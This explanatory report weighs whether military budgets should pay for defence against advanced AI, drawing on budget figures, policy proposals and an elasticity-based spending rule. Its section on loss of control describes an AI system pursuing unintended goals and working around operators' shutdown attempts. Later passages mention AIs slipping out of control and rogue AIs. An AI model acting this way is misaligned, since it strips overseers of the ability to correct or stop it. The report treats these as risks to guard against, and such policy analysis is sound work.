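# Should Military Budgets Pay for Defence Against Advanced AI?

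## What would it mean to defend against AI with a military budget?

Defence against AI means spending to protect a population from harm by AI systems, or by people who use them to do damage. The debate concerns advanced AI, meaning systems at or beyond today's frontier, including hypothetical ones that would outperform people at most intellectual work. Because governments spend far less on this defence than on their armed forces, some writers and policy figures want part of the military budget to pay for it. Critics reply that the danger is too speculative to budget for, or that nobody knows what to buy, and some add that the money is needed more against conventional enemies.

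### What a defence budget pays for

Nearly all of a defence budget goes on people, day-to-day operations, weapons and research. In the American request for fiscal year 2027 (October 2026 to September 2027), the White House (2026) put military personnel at $205.1 billion, including pay, bonuses, allowances and health care. Operation and maintenance, which covers fuel, training, repairs and the upkeep of bases, comes to about $430.7 billion according to The Dallas Express' *Behind Trump’s FY2027 War Budget*, which took the figure from the official budget books. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) puts procurement, the purchase of weapons and equipment, at $413.1 billion and research, development and testing at $343.7 billion. Those two make up 52.2% of the whole in the *FY2027 Budget Request* (2026) from the Department of War (the Pentagon's secondary name since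 September 2025). Personnel works out at about 14% and operations at 30%, and the remaining 4% or so goes on smaller accounts such as construction and family housing.

That adds up to roughly $1.45 trillion. The White House fact sheet *Rebuilding Our Military* (2026) gives a broader figure of $1.5 trillion, since national defence in American budgeting also includes work outside the Pentagon, such as the Department of Energy's nuclear warheads. It gives $1 trillion for the year before.

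Congress has not agreed to any of this, so the $1.5 trillion is a proposal rather than what America spends on defence. About $1.1 trillion of the Pentagon's request is discretionary money, which Congress votes on each year. The other $350 billion is mandatory money, which needs a separate law. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes the prospects for both as uncertain now that Democrats are about to take over both chambers. Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026) reported that the Senate's appropriators published a defence bill of $1.072 trillion in November. In early December, according to Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026), the government was still running on a stopgap law that held spending largely at the 2026 level, and the White House was preparing for an extension to the end of March.

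NATO's estimates are better for comparing countries because they apply one definition to every member. The July edition puts 2026 spending at $1.03 trillion for the United States, $110 billion for the United Kingdom, and over $1.8 trillion for all 32 members, with an average of 2.86% of GDP (Donmez, 2026, *NATO defense spending projected to top $1.8T in 2026*). Britain's share is 2.56% and America's 3.17%, according to *Големи изненади в НАТО с парите за отбрана* (2026), a Bulgarian news report on the same release. *Defence Spending* (2026), from the Estonian research centre ICDS, gives much lower NATO figures of $850 billion for the United States and $634 billion for Europe and Canada, less than $1.5 trillion in total. These figures are lower because they use 2021 prices and exchange rates to remove the effects of inflation and currency swings.

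The mix differs between members too. According to figures in CSIS's *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026), the average NATO country put nearly 32% of its spending into equipment in 2025 and 35% into personnel, down from almost 60% in 2014. NATO counts pensions as personnel spending, so the 35% isn't directly comparable with the American 14% above. It also averages over countries of very different sizes.

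NATO (2026) defines defence expenditure as what a national government spends to meet the needs of its own or its allies' armed forces, and explicitly excludes civil defence. This exclusion matters for AI because much of what a country might do to protect itself would look more like civil defence than military work. Under the target that the allies agreed in 2025, a member could not count such work towards the 3.5% of GDP for core defence, though some of it might fit the separate category of up to 1.5% for resilience, networks and innovation.

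### Buying AI and protecting against it

Armed forces already buy a lot of AI. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a report by a Harvard study group, lists the main uses as picking out targets from satellite images and drone footage, running war games, predicting when equipment will need repair, and planning supplies. It also cites an estimate that military spending on AI worldwide doubled from $4.6 billion in 2022 to $9.2 billion in 2023, but spending is growing so fast that these figures are already out of date. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request includes over $20 billion for cyber capabilities and more than $74 billion for drones and defences against them.

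Very little of this spending is defence against AI as defined above. The cyber money comes closest. According to the Department of War, part of it pays for operations against adversaries' networks, and part for securing weapons, the department's own computers and its suppliers' networks. A hospital or water company outside those networks benefits only if American cyber forces happen to disrupt its attacker abroad. A defence ministry could double its purchases of AI and leave civilians as exposed as before. This is easy to miss because a budget line with "AI" in its title can pay for using AI or for defending against it.

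People who worry about advanced AI usually have one of three dangers to the population in mind, and a military budget suits some of these dangers better than others.

The most familiar threat is a rival state's AI. An opponent with better systems might find targets faster, coordinate swarms of drones or break into networks that used to be safe. China, for example, ties its civilian AI industry to its armed forces through its policy of military-civil fusion, and the Belfer Center report mentions researchers at Xi'an Technological University who used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to generate military simulations without human help. Defence ministries know how to think about this sort of threat. The adversary is a state with something to lose, so deterrence can work, and in this case buying AI for one's own forces may well be part of the answer.

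Misuse is people deliberately using AI to cause harm, for instance by launching a cyberattack on a power grid or making a biological weapon. States can do this too, but the new worry is about small groups and individuals. Some developers publish their models for anyone to download, and nobody can recall a model after that. The study group at the Belfer Center expects such open models to let terrorist groups and militias do more damage than they could before. Fighter aircraft are little use against a handful of people in a flat, and threats of retaliation may not deter them. Protecting people from this kind of harm is more like policing, public health and computer security.

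Loss of control is the strangest of the three and divides opinion most. It means that AI systems act against their operators' intentions and cannot readily be stopped. This could happen without anyone intending harm. A company might give a very capable system a goal and wide access to computers, and the system might then pursue that goal in ways its operators never wanted and work around their attempts to shut it down. Stanford GSB (2026), the university's business school, compares the extreme case to an alien of superhuman intelligence that wipes out its hosts, perhaps without malice. That would be an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Loss of control could begin in a data centre at home or inside a military programme, so more military AI might reduce the danger from a rival but increase this one. The Belfer Center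 group has a milder version of the same worry, that relying too much on AI in command decisions could start fights that no government intended.

### What the world spends on AI safety now

Spending on "AI safety" is the closest thing to an existing budget for these dangers. It covers alignment research (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), tests for dangerous abilities, and some policy work. There seems to be no official total, and estimates are rough.

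Philanthropy is the best documented part. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest compiled in mid-2026, lists what each of the main donors gave in 2025 and expects to give in 2026. The total is about $550 million for 2025 and close to $1.8 billion for 2026. Most of the money in both years comes from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which gave $400 million in 2025 and expects to give $1 billion in 2026. The 2026 total is uncertain because it includes two rough estimates. The $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation is a guess at how much of a $1 billion plan for all causes will go to AI, and the $350 million through the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy comes from doubling a half-year's figure. The bulletin also counts some money twice, where one listed funder gives to another, and it leaves out companies and governments.

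The only source for spending by companies, governments and universities is a weak one, the online wiki EA Crux Project's *Safety Spending at Scale*. It estimates that in 2025 the leading AI companies spent $400–700 million, governments $100–200 million and universities $50–100 million. Nobody seems to have verified these estimates, and the wiki's figure for philanthropy, $150–250 million, is less than half the bulletin's figure for that year, so its other estimates may be off by as much. Using the bulletin's figure for philanthropy and the wiki's for everything else, the world spent roughly $1.1–1.6 billion on AI safety in 2025. If donors give what they have said they will, spending should exceed $2 billion in 2026, with nearly all of the growth coming from private giving.

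The government figure matters most for a debate about public budgets, but it's also among the least certain. When governments set up their first AI safety institutes in 2023 and 2024, funding was about $100 million in Britain, $50 million in Canada and $10 million in the United States, according to EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources*, another page of the same wiki.

All these totals only roughly measure spending on defence against AI. They are inflated by the companies' share, which includes training methods that make a chatbot better behaved but also easier to sell. They also leave out ordinary computer security and pandemic preparation, which would both limit the harm from misuse of AI. A government that already spends heavily on those is better defended against AI than you would guess from its "AI safety" budget.

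### What a transfer would have to beat

Whether a government should move money depends on what that money already does. Economists call this opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative the spender gives up. Measuring it requires looking at the right part of the budget.

Suppose a country spends $100 billion a year on its armed forces, and that this prevents $300 billion of expected losses from war (the size of the possible losses multiplied by their probability). The average benefit is $3 of prevented loss per dollar. Most of that benefit comes from the early billions, which bought the forces that make an invasion hopeless. The last billion bought a few extra aircraft and prevents only $0.5 billion of loss. The marginal benefit, which is the gain from spending one more dollar or the loss from spending one less, is therefore 50 cents. Suppose also that an extra billion for defence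 against AI would prevent $0.8 billion of loss, or 80 cents per dollar. That should be compared with the marginal 50 cents rather than the average $3, because moving a billion from the air force to AI defence would give up $0.5 billion of protection and gain $0.8 billion.

The same caution applies to AI safety research. Even if the first $100 million was very effective, the next billion may not be.

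The example also shows that the answer depends on who is choosing. A defence minister with a fixed budget can choose between aircraft and AI, so for her the opportunity cost of the AI programme is $0.5 billion and the programme is worth having. A finance minister could also leave the billion with taxpayers, to whom it is worth $1 billion. For him that is the best alternative, and the programme, which prevents only $0.8 billion, fails. (He should also be asking why he is paying for the last few aircraft.)

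### Reallocation, new money and relabelling

This is why it matters exactly what a proposal asks for. Reallocation moves money already in a defence budget to another purpose. Its supporters have to show that the next dollar spent on AI does more good than the last dollar spent on the armed forces, and accept that the armed forces lose something.

If the money is new, the armed forces keep their budget, and AI defence has to be weighed against higher taxes, more borrowing or cuts elsewhere. The size of the military budget is then relevant only as evidence of what a country can afford when it feels threatened. Governments find new money for defence when they want to. Legal 500 reported that the White House has asked Congress for $67 billion on top of the 2026 budget for operations against Iran. An argument for new money can succeed where one for reallocation fails. If every military dollar,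 including the last, really did prevent $3 of loss, an AI programme that prevented $1.50 per dollar would still deserve funding, but it would be a mistake to take the money from the armed forces.

Relabelling means counting civil spending as defence. A science ministry's laboratory for testing AI models might appear in next year's defence total with the same staff and budget, without making anyone safer. A government may still have political reasons to do this, since a security label may shield a programme from cuts or help a country meet a pledge to its allies. A government can also change the legal channel for funding without changing its purpose. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* takes nearly $69 billion that the White House had requested as one-time mandatory funding and provides it as ordinary annual funding, still for the armed forces.

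A call to "divert" money towards AI safety need not involve the armed forces. The economist Charles Jones thinks that current spending on AI risk is far too low. In Stanford GSB's account of his work, the money for safety research comes from the race to build more capable AI systems.

Even with these definitions, whether money counts as reallocated or new can depend on the baseline. Suppose Congress gave defence against AI $10 billion of the increase that the White House wants for 2027. The Pentagon would get $10 billion less than the White House requested, but it would lose nothing compared with its 2026 budget. Until Congress passes the increase, the $10 billion is new money, because nobody can reallocate money that is not yet in the budget.

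## Who has asked for military money or military agencies to be turned to this threat?

Few people have explicitly asked for money to be moved from a military budget to defence against AI. Some cite the military budget to show how much a government will spend on security. Others want the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies to take on this threat, or want public money to go to civilian laboratories. None of the campaigners, researchers and legislators who come closest names a share of a defence budget that should go to defence against AI. The clearest call for a transfer dates from 2021, and its organisers wanted the money for other problems.

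### The military budget as a yardstick

*A better statement on AI risk*, an anonymous post published in late 2024 on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with people who worry about advanced AI, proposed a "Statement on AI Inconsistency" for experts to sign. The author compared the $800 billion a year spent on the American military with the less than $0.1 billion spent on AI alignment and safety. The author asked why the gap was so large if a superintelligent AI was as likely to invade the United States as all other countries combined, and attributed it to habit.

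The anonymous author modelled the new statement on the 2023 Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many leading researchers signed the 2023 statement, but the author thought governments had found it too easy to satisfy, since a minister could set up a small safety institute and consider the matter closed. A ratio of 8,000 to 1 is harder to dismiss, because it stays embarrassing until the spending changes. The author, who claimed "zero connections, zero resources, zero experience", wanted the Future of Life Institute or the Center for AI Safety to publish the new statement and collect signatures, and wrote to both without much hope of a reply.

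The revised *A better statement on AI risk* drops the odd comparison of invasions and says that superintelligence threatens America as much as all military threats combined. It also adds the argument that anyone who defends the spending gap must be almost certain that no AI catastrophe will happen. Knight Lee bases the whole appeal in *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter* on this argument. Lee demands that a government that spends 8,000 times less on alignment than on its military either believe the risk is 8,000 times smaller or greatly increase alignment spending. The same person probably wrote both, since the Letter has a higher version number than the Statement, ends with the same line, and mentions a previous draft.

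Lee is the only signatory listed, so the Letter has none of the authority of the Statement on AI Risk and is interesting only for its argument. Its request is also more modest than the comparison suggests. Lee asks for new money but names no sum and never asks the armed forces to give anything up, so a government that raised taxes to pay for alignment research would have done all that Lee wants.

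The few readers who commented were mostly unconvinced. One thought the military comparison unhelpful, arguing that risk alone is a poor guide to budgets and that politicians hear demands to spend or face catastrophe all the time. That reader would have preferred a plain call to stop the development of dangerous AI. Another objected that the case for extra spending depends on how much good it does, whatever the size of the risk. Lee added a footnote in reply, granting that the argument assumes an extra 10% of spending would cut both risks by similar proportions.

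The longest exchange was about what the money would buy. A reader pointed out that armed forces know how to use more money (they buy more of what they have and develop better versions), whereas nobody knows how to buy AI safety. Lee answered by imagining a country whose enemies have built drone swarms that can destroy all its tanks and aircraft carriers. Every countermeasure fails in tests, and the experts disagree about what to try next. Lee asked whether that country would slash its military budget because it had run out of ideas. The reader replied that he would look for competent people and pay for what they recommended, but that a budget has to be based on concrete plans rather than determination. Lee then suggested some plans, including better security at AI companies, research grants and a reserve to compensate workers and businesses if a government had to shut down AI in a hurry,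 but admitted that the list was probably not good enough.

Lee's story is a fair argument for funding research when nobody has a solution, but it is little help in deciding how much to spend. A country would be unwise to order a thousand lasers before it had a working design.

One reader also feared that spending on safety would only speed up AI. Lee replied that an extra $1 billion would add five to ten times the existing budget to alignment, which then received $0.1–0.2 billion worldwide. The same sum, Lee said, would add at most half a percent to the hundreds of billions spent on making AI more capable. The alignment figure is now out of date. The world seems to have spent $1.1–1.6 billion on AI safety in 2025, so another billion would add 60–90%. That is still a far larger proportion than it would add to spending on capabilities. But Lee's reply assumes that safety work doesn't itself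 make AI more capable, and some of the companies' safety work does.

### An actual transfer, for other purposes

Two physicists, Matteo Smerlak and Carlo Rovelli, asked all members of the United Nations to negotiate a joint cut in military spending of 2% every year for five years. Half the savings would go to a UN-supervised fund for pandemics, climate change and extreme poverty, but not AI, and each government would keep the other half to use as it liked. The appeal was launched on 14 December 2021 and had more than 46,000 signatures on an online petition a month later, according to Yue (2022). The text, which appears in the InterAcademy Partnership's *Global Peace Dividend*, had the backing of 56 Nobel laureates and the presidents of several science academies.

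It matters that the cuts would be joint. A country that cuts its forces alone gives up some protection, but if its rivals cut by the same proportion, the balance between them hardly changes. The transfer then gives up much less security than a defence minister would calculate by looking only at her own budget. Smerlak and Rovelli cited as a precedent the treaties under which Washington and Moscow reduced their nuclear arsenals by 90%. Warheads are easier to count than budgets, however, and a government that cheated on a spending pact would gain an advantage over those that kept to it.

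The appeal promised savings of as much as $1 trillion by 2030. If world military spending had otherwise stayed at $2 trillion a year, five successive cuts of 2% would have saved about $585 billion by the end of the fifth year. The savings would have reached $1 trillion if governments had then held spending at the lower level for a little over two more years, or if spending would otherwise have grown by about 1.4% a year. Both are reasonable assumptions. The first year's cut alone would have put about $20 billion into the fund, over ten times what the world spent on AI safety in 2025.

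Smerlak (2022), in *A Small Cut in World Military Spending*, was still arguing for a joint cut on 17 March 2022, three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. NATO's members have since agreed, in 2025, to a higher spending target. A similar appeal to fund defence against advanced AI would face the same obstacle, because the benefit of a joint cut disappears if a major rival won't join.

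### New work for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies

Another kind of proposal would change what the security services do but not the size of the military budget. In his talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness* (2025), Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, argues that America is in two races. The first, which he says Washington understands, is against China for economic and military supremacy. The second is towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and then superintelligence. Beall sees humanity as competing against time and its own creations in this second race, and he thinks it matters more than the race against China. He wants America to win the first race "without triggering disaster in the second".

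Beall proposes measures for both races, and the two sets are sometimes in tension. For the first race, he wants stricter controls on exports of AI chips, quicker adoption of AI by the armed forces and faster progress on Golden Dome, President Trump's missile defence scheme. For the second, he wants shutdown mechanisms that an AI can't override, and classified tests of whether models could help people make weapons or could slip out of control. He also thinks America probably needs a "grand bargain" with China, because neither country currently knows how to build advanced systems that it can reliably steer. A Pentagon in a hurry to deploy AI seems unlikely to be the most patient judge of whether that AI is safe, and Beall doesn't say which agency should run the tests.

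He does say that the government should fund alignment research "at levels matching the Manhattan Project", the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. He gives no dollar figure, and the comparison can produce very different ones. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, put the project's cost at 0.4% of American GDP. The same share of today's GDP would be about $130 billion a year, or an eighth of American military spending by NATO's count. Adjusting the wartime cost only for inflation would give a much smaller sum, because the economy has grown so much since 1945.

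Beall also doesn't say where the money should come from. He says that the Department of Defense should be "twice as lethal at half the cost", which, taken literally, would free hundreds of billions of dollars. But he says this in a passage about cutting bureaucracy and getting AI to the troops, and he never connects the savings to alignment research. His proposal therefore combines new money with a new mission, and anyone who reads it as a reallocation has to make that connection themselves.

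Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (founder of the data company Scale AI) would give much of the work to spies and hackers. They name the same dangers as before (rival states, terrorists and uncontrolled AI), and their answer to rival states is a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They argue that a country racing towards superintelligence threatens everyone else whether it keeps control of the system or loses it. Its rivals therefore have a reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds, and a government that expects sabotage has less reason to race.

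The sabotage would escalate in steps. Spies would first read a developer's internal messages, and hackers might then quietly corrupt the training of a new model. If that failed, a state could openly attack data centres or their power plants with computer viruses or, as a last resort, missiles. The authors want governments to improve their tools for such cyberattacks, make the steps clear to rivals in advance, and build data centres far from cities. They also want some form of inspection, so that states don't attack data centres that only run chatbots.

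To guard against terrorists, *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes tracking AI chips to prevent smuggling and protecting the weights of powerful models, the files of numbers that a thief would need to run a copy. Its executive summary does not request a budget. Neither does the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper*, in which the fund's director, Varun Krovi, urges policymakers to put the strategy into action.

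Most of the deterrence part would give existing military staff a new mission. Military hackers could watch a foreign AI laboratory with their current staff, tools and budget, but they would have less time to watch a foreign navy. The plan would also protect the population unevenly, because it would rely on China to stop a dangerous American project.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has suggested a different kind of "Manhattan Project", a government project to build superintelligence. Hendrycks and his co-authors also reject this idea. They think the project's site would be visible from space and would invite attack long before the project succeeded. Beall wants wartime sums for making AI safe, while the Commission's project would build it, so a legislator can't tell from the name alone whether he is voting for defence against AI or for more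 powerful AI.

### Laboratories outside the armed forces

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, wants some research on defence against AI to be kept secret, as military research is, but does not want the military to be in charge of it. In his *NAIAC written statement* of August 2023 (Bengio, 2023), he asked an American advisory committee for "massive investments" in two kinds of research, without giving a figure. He wanted academic laboratories to do open research on AI safety, and classified research to develop countermeasures against rogue AIs, by which he means dangerous systems that pursue harmful goals, whether or not anyone intended them to.

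A month later, Bengio (2023) set out the full proposal in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*. He argues that regulation is insufficient because some countries will have weak rules and some people will ignore them, so humanity needs a "Plan B". He wants several democracies to set up a network of non-profit laboratories. These would build safe AI systems able to defend against rogue ones, and would share their results only within the network. (In the committee statement he suggested the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of America, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.) If one laboratory lost control of a system, the others could respond with AI of similar power. The member countries' national-security agencies would help to identify threats and put the defences in place.

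Under Bengio's proposal, governments would provide most of the money but wouldn't run the laboratories. He worries that a government would use the results to seek military or economic dominance, which could start an arms race in which safety came second. To prevent this, he wants countries to negotiate the funding together and forbid the laboratories from pursuing either kind of dominance. He doesn't ask for the money to come from defence budgets. A defence ministry could pay its country's share, which would count as reallocation, but it is also the kind of funder he has in mind when he warns about conditions attached to the money.

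Bengio acknowledges that a defensive AI strong enough to beat a rogue one might itself go rogue, and that nobody yet knows how to guarantee that it won't. The laboratories would have to make a good deal of progress on alignment before their main product was safe to use.

### Laws instead of money

In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026), Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, calls for a ban on superintelligence rather than defence money. He compares superintelligence with nuclear war, and points out that Britain's AI Security Institute only tests models that companies agree to submit and couldn't protect the country if someone built a superintelligent system. He wants the ban to start in Britain and then spread through a coalition of states, but he doesn't say who would check that other countries were keeping to it, or what the checking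 would cost.

The main bills in the US Congress in 2026 would also mainly regulate developers. The most elaborate bill in WLRN's mid-September survey, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, is the Frontier Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July with four other sponsors. It would require audits of AI developers and create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who could license independent bodies to assess developers. The commerce secretary could suspend a company's work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July, would require developers of advanced systems to maintain a way of shutting them down.

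Other plans were at an earlier stage. On 3 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to permanently ban companies from developing or deploying superintelligence. Six days later Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced a bill that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency, work out how to find and control AI agents (systems that carry out tasks without constant supervision). According to WLRN, substantive action was unlikely before the midterm elections because the House had only a week left to sit. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in January will lapse.

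As WLRN describes them, none of these bills moves money into or out of the Pentagon. Companies would pay much of the cost, and the new public duties would fall mainly on the Commerce Department, whose spending on them would be new civil money. A working kill switch would defend against AI without appearing in a defence budget, so a legislator who can get protection that way has less reason to take money from the armed forces. But Congress can't make a Chinese laboratory or a criminal who has downloaded an open model install one. So any case for using military money has to rest largely on dangers that domestic law can't reach.

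## Does the gap between military and AI safety budgets show an inconsistency?

Knight Lee's *AI Belief-Consistency Letter* accuses governments of inconsistency, a more serious charge than spending too little. If Lee is right, a minister who accepts both the military budget and the AI safety budget is committed to a belief about AI that few people would defend publicly. The argument fails as Lee states it, but a weaker version holds.

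### The Letter's arithmetic

Lee compares America's $800 billion military budget with the $0.1 billion spent on AI alignment, a ratio of 8,000 to 1. Lee then supposes that the military risk to America is no worse than an 8% chance, by 2100, of a catastrophe that kills one person in ten. A government whose spending matches its beliefs must think AI is 8,000 times less dangerous, which implies a 0.001% chance of a similar catastrophe from AI.

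The last step shows that, to put the risk at 0.001%, the minister must be at least 99.95% sure that further study wouldn't bring her to 2%, roughly the lowest of the estimates that Lee cites. Her estimate today should equal the average of the estimates she might end up with, weighted by how likely each one is. A 1% chance of ending up at 2% would add 0.02% to that average, which is already twenty times her whole estimate. She can allow at most a 0.05% chance, since 0.05% of 2% is 0.001%.

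That step is sound, and Lee has sources for most of the inputs. The military figure is $820 billion for 2024, rounded down. The AI figure is the low end of a 2023 estimate of $0.1–0.2 billion worldwide, so Lee is comparing one country's military spending with the whole world's spending on alignment research. The 8% has no source. Lee explained it in a footnote after a reader asked where the numbers came from.

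But the 8% matters very little. Even if a military catastrophe were certain by 2100, dividing by 8,000 would give only 0.0125% for AI, and the minister would still have to be more than 99% sure she was right. The result depends almost entirely on Lee's other unsourced assumption, that a 10% increase in spending would cut both risks by similar proportions.

### The ratio today

Both budgets have grown since Lee wrote. American spending on national defence, including nuclear weapons work, is $1.05 trillion for fiscal year 2026 (Liang and Flatoff, 2026, *U.S. Defense Spending Rises by More Than 17 Percent*). Global spending on AI safety should pass $2 billion in 2026 if donors keep their promises.

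| Comparison | Ratio | AI risk implied by an 8% military risk | Confidence needed that 2% won't prove right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee's figures | 8,000 | 0.001% | 99.95% |
| US defence and all AI safety spending, 2026 | about 525 | 0.015% | 99.2% |
| US defence (2026) and governments' AI safety spending worldwide (2025) | 5,250–10,500 | 0.0008–0.0015% | 99.92–99.96% |

Congress hasn't settled the 2027 defence budget. The $1.15 trillion in the Senate Armed Services Committee's bill would be about 575 times AI safety spending, if that spending stayed at $2 billion. President Trump has said that his $1.5 trillion request "cannot be cut", according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’*, and that amount would be 750 times AI safety spending.

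Lee's comparison still largely holds as a criticism of governments, although the estimate of what they spend is weak. But the value of an extra dollar depends on everything already spent, whoever spent it, so 525 is the better figure for setting a budget. It also weakens the charge of inconsistency, because some sceptics really are 99.2% sure that they won't change their minds about AI.

A government could also lower its ratio of military to AI safety spending without protecting anyone. The Pentagon's 2027 request includes $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Relabelling that as AI safety would bring the ratio down to about 30, though the money would still buy AI for the government's own use. Cutting the armed forces and leaving the AI safety budget alone would also lower the ratio, so the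 ratio can't show which of the two budgets is wrong.

### Why the size of a risk doesn't settle the budget

One reader called the Letter's opening step a non sequitur, because the right amounts to spend on two problems need not be proportional to their risks. Lee replied that if a manager hires Alice instead of Bob, we assume he thinks Alice is better for the company, and if he doesn't think so, he owes us an explanation.

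The gap doesn't necessarily show an inconsistency, because budgets should follow marginal benefit, and a large risk can be very hard to reduce. A town might expect equal losses from floods and earthquakes and still spend nearly all its money on flood walls, because the walls work and it can't afford to rebuild its old brick houses.

Cox (2012), in *Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets*, simulated a manager with a fixed budget and many risks to reduce. When the manager used common formulas for the size of a risk, such as probability times impact, they achieved as little as 60% of the best possible risk reduction. Ranking projects by risk reduction per dollar achieved 98–100%, except at the very smallest budgets.

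Bland, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Resource Allocation*, describe a similar result from biosecurity, which aims to keep out pests and diseases. In an exercise with 50 hypothetical plant invasions, choosing projects by benefit per dollar gave a 25% higher return on public money than choosing them by each weed's risk score.

Neither result shows how wrong Lee might be. Cox drew the components of his risks from uniform distributions, which seldom produce one risk thousands of times harder to reduce than another, but the risks from AI and war might differ by that much.

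The size of a risk can at least set an upper limit on spending. Gordon and Loeb showed in 2002 that, under fairly broad assumptions, an organisation should never spend more than about 37% of its expected loss on protecting its information. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the best amount is often far lower, because the last weaknesses are the most expensive to remove. But Lee needs a minimum, and the size of the risk alone doesn't set one.

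### A better rule

The missing quantity is the elasticity of risk, which Jones (2025) defines in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* as the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The correct rule uses this elasticity and takes only a few lines.

Suppose a government spends *x* a year on a threat. The remaining risk is *p*, the loss if it happens is *L*, and the elasticity is *e*. Raising spending by 1% costs 0.01*x*. It lowers the risk by *e* percent, which prevents an expected loss of 0.01 × *e* × *p* × *L*. Dividing the gain by the cost gives:

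benefit of the next dollar = (*e* × *p* × *L*) ÷ *x*

If the next dollar does more good against AI than in the armed forces, the government should move it, and it should keep moving dollars until the two benefits are equal. Setting them equal and rearranging gives:

AI spending ÷ military spending = (*e* × *p* × *L* for AI) ÷ (*e* × *p* × *L* for military threats)

So the best split gives each budget a share proportional to its remaining risk times loss times elasticity. Lee's version, in which budgets are proportional to risks, is the special case where both risks have the same loss and elasticity. The rule only divides a fixed total, so it tests whether money should move from one budget to the other. Both budgets could pass and still be too small or too large.

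Suppose the remaining risks and the losses are equal for military threats and AI, and the armed forces get $800 billion. If spending on AI has one hundredth of the elasticity of military spending, the rule supports $8 billion for AI. The elasticity would have to be 8,000 times smaller to support only $0.1 billion, which is what Lee thought the world was spending. Lee conceded that the Letter would be defeated if 10% more spending cut military risk by 10% and AI risk by only 0.1%. But that is the same hundredfold difference, and it still supports eighty times Lee's estimate of world spending, so Lee was wrong to concede the point.

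At today's budgets, the same example is much closer to break-even. Take Lee's figures of 8% for military risk and 2% for AI risk, and assume the elasticity for AI spending is one-hundredth of that for military spending. A defence budget of $1.05 trillion would then justify spending about $2.6 billion on AI safety, and the world is already on course to spend over $2 billion. If AI risk were 12%, the highest estimate Lee cites, the justified amount would be about $16 billion. A sceptic no longer needs an absurd belief to defend the present split and can do so by holding that AI risk is low and that spending does little to reduce it.

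Lee overlooks that the risk in the rule is what remains after the money has been spent. If the money works well, the risk shrinks quickly, and so does the case for spending more. The table below shows how much must be spent on AI safety before the next dollar does no more good there than in the armed forces. It assumes that the two losses are equal, that the two risks are equal at Lee's budgets, and that spending on the armed forces stays at $800 billion with an elasticity of 1.

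| Elasticity of AI risk | AI spending supported | Share of the AI risk left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $9 billion | 1% |
| 0.1 | $44 billion | 55% |
| 0.01 | $8 billion | 96% |
| 0.001 | $0.8 billion | 99.8% |
| 0.000125 | $0.1 billion | 100% |

The top row is roughly Lee's own assumption. It supports $9 billion, far less than the Pentagon's budget, because that amount would already remove 99% of the problem. An elasticity a hundred times lower supports nearly the same budget because, although almost all of the risk remains, each dollar does less to reduce it. An elasticity of 1 for military spending probably overstates its effect, as it means that doubling the budget would halve the risk. If both elasticities were 0.1, the same method would support about $350 billion for AI safety.

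Nobody seems to have measured either elasticity. Jones finds it plausible that the figure for AI is at least 0.01 and uses that as a cautious minimum, but it is a guess for a rough calculation. Lee offers an elasticity of 0.01 as an implausible exception. In the comments on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten), a forum post about Jones's paper, one reader said the summary left out the risk reduction per dollar.

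### A 50% chance that the money works

Lee handles doubts about effectiveness by averaging over them. Suppose there is a 50% chance that 10% more spending would cut AI risk by 10%, and a 50% chance that it would do nothing. The expected cut is 5%, so Lee concludes that spending on AI safety should be at least half as effective as military spending, or at any rate within an order of magnitude of it.

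The arithmetic is right, and it answers the simple objection that a safety programme might not work. Doubt about a programme is a reason to discount it by the probability of failure. A 50% chance of failure would only halve the justified spending, while the budgets differ by a factor of 8,000. If the risks were equal, the chance of success would have to be as low as about 1 in 8,000 for Lee's $0.1 billion to be enough. With today's budget ratio and Lee's figures for the risks, 2% for AI and 8% for war, that threshold rises to about 1 in 130.

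The 50% itself has no source, however, and multiplying averages can mislead. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it's easy, the risk is only 0.2% and the elasticity is 1. If it's hard, the risk is 3.8% and money does nothing. The average risk is 2% and the average elasticity is 0.5, which multiply to 1%. But money helps only in the case where the risk is already small, so the correct figure is half of 0.2%, or 0.1%. Lee's method would overstate the benefit tenfold. Correcting for that would still leave a ratio of 8,000 large, but it matters when the ratio is in the hundreds.

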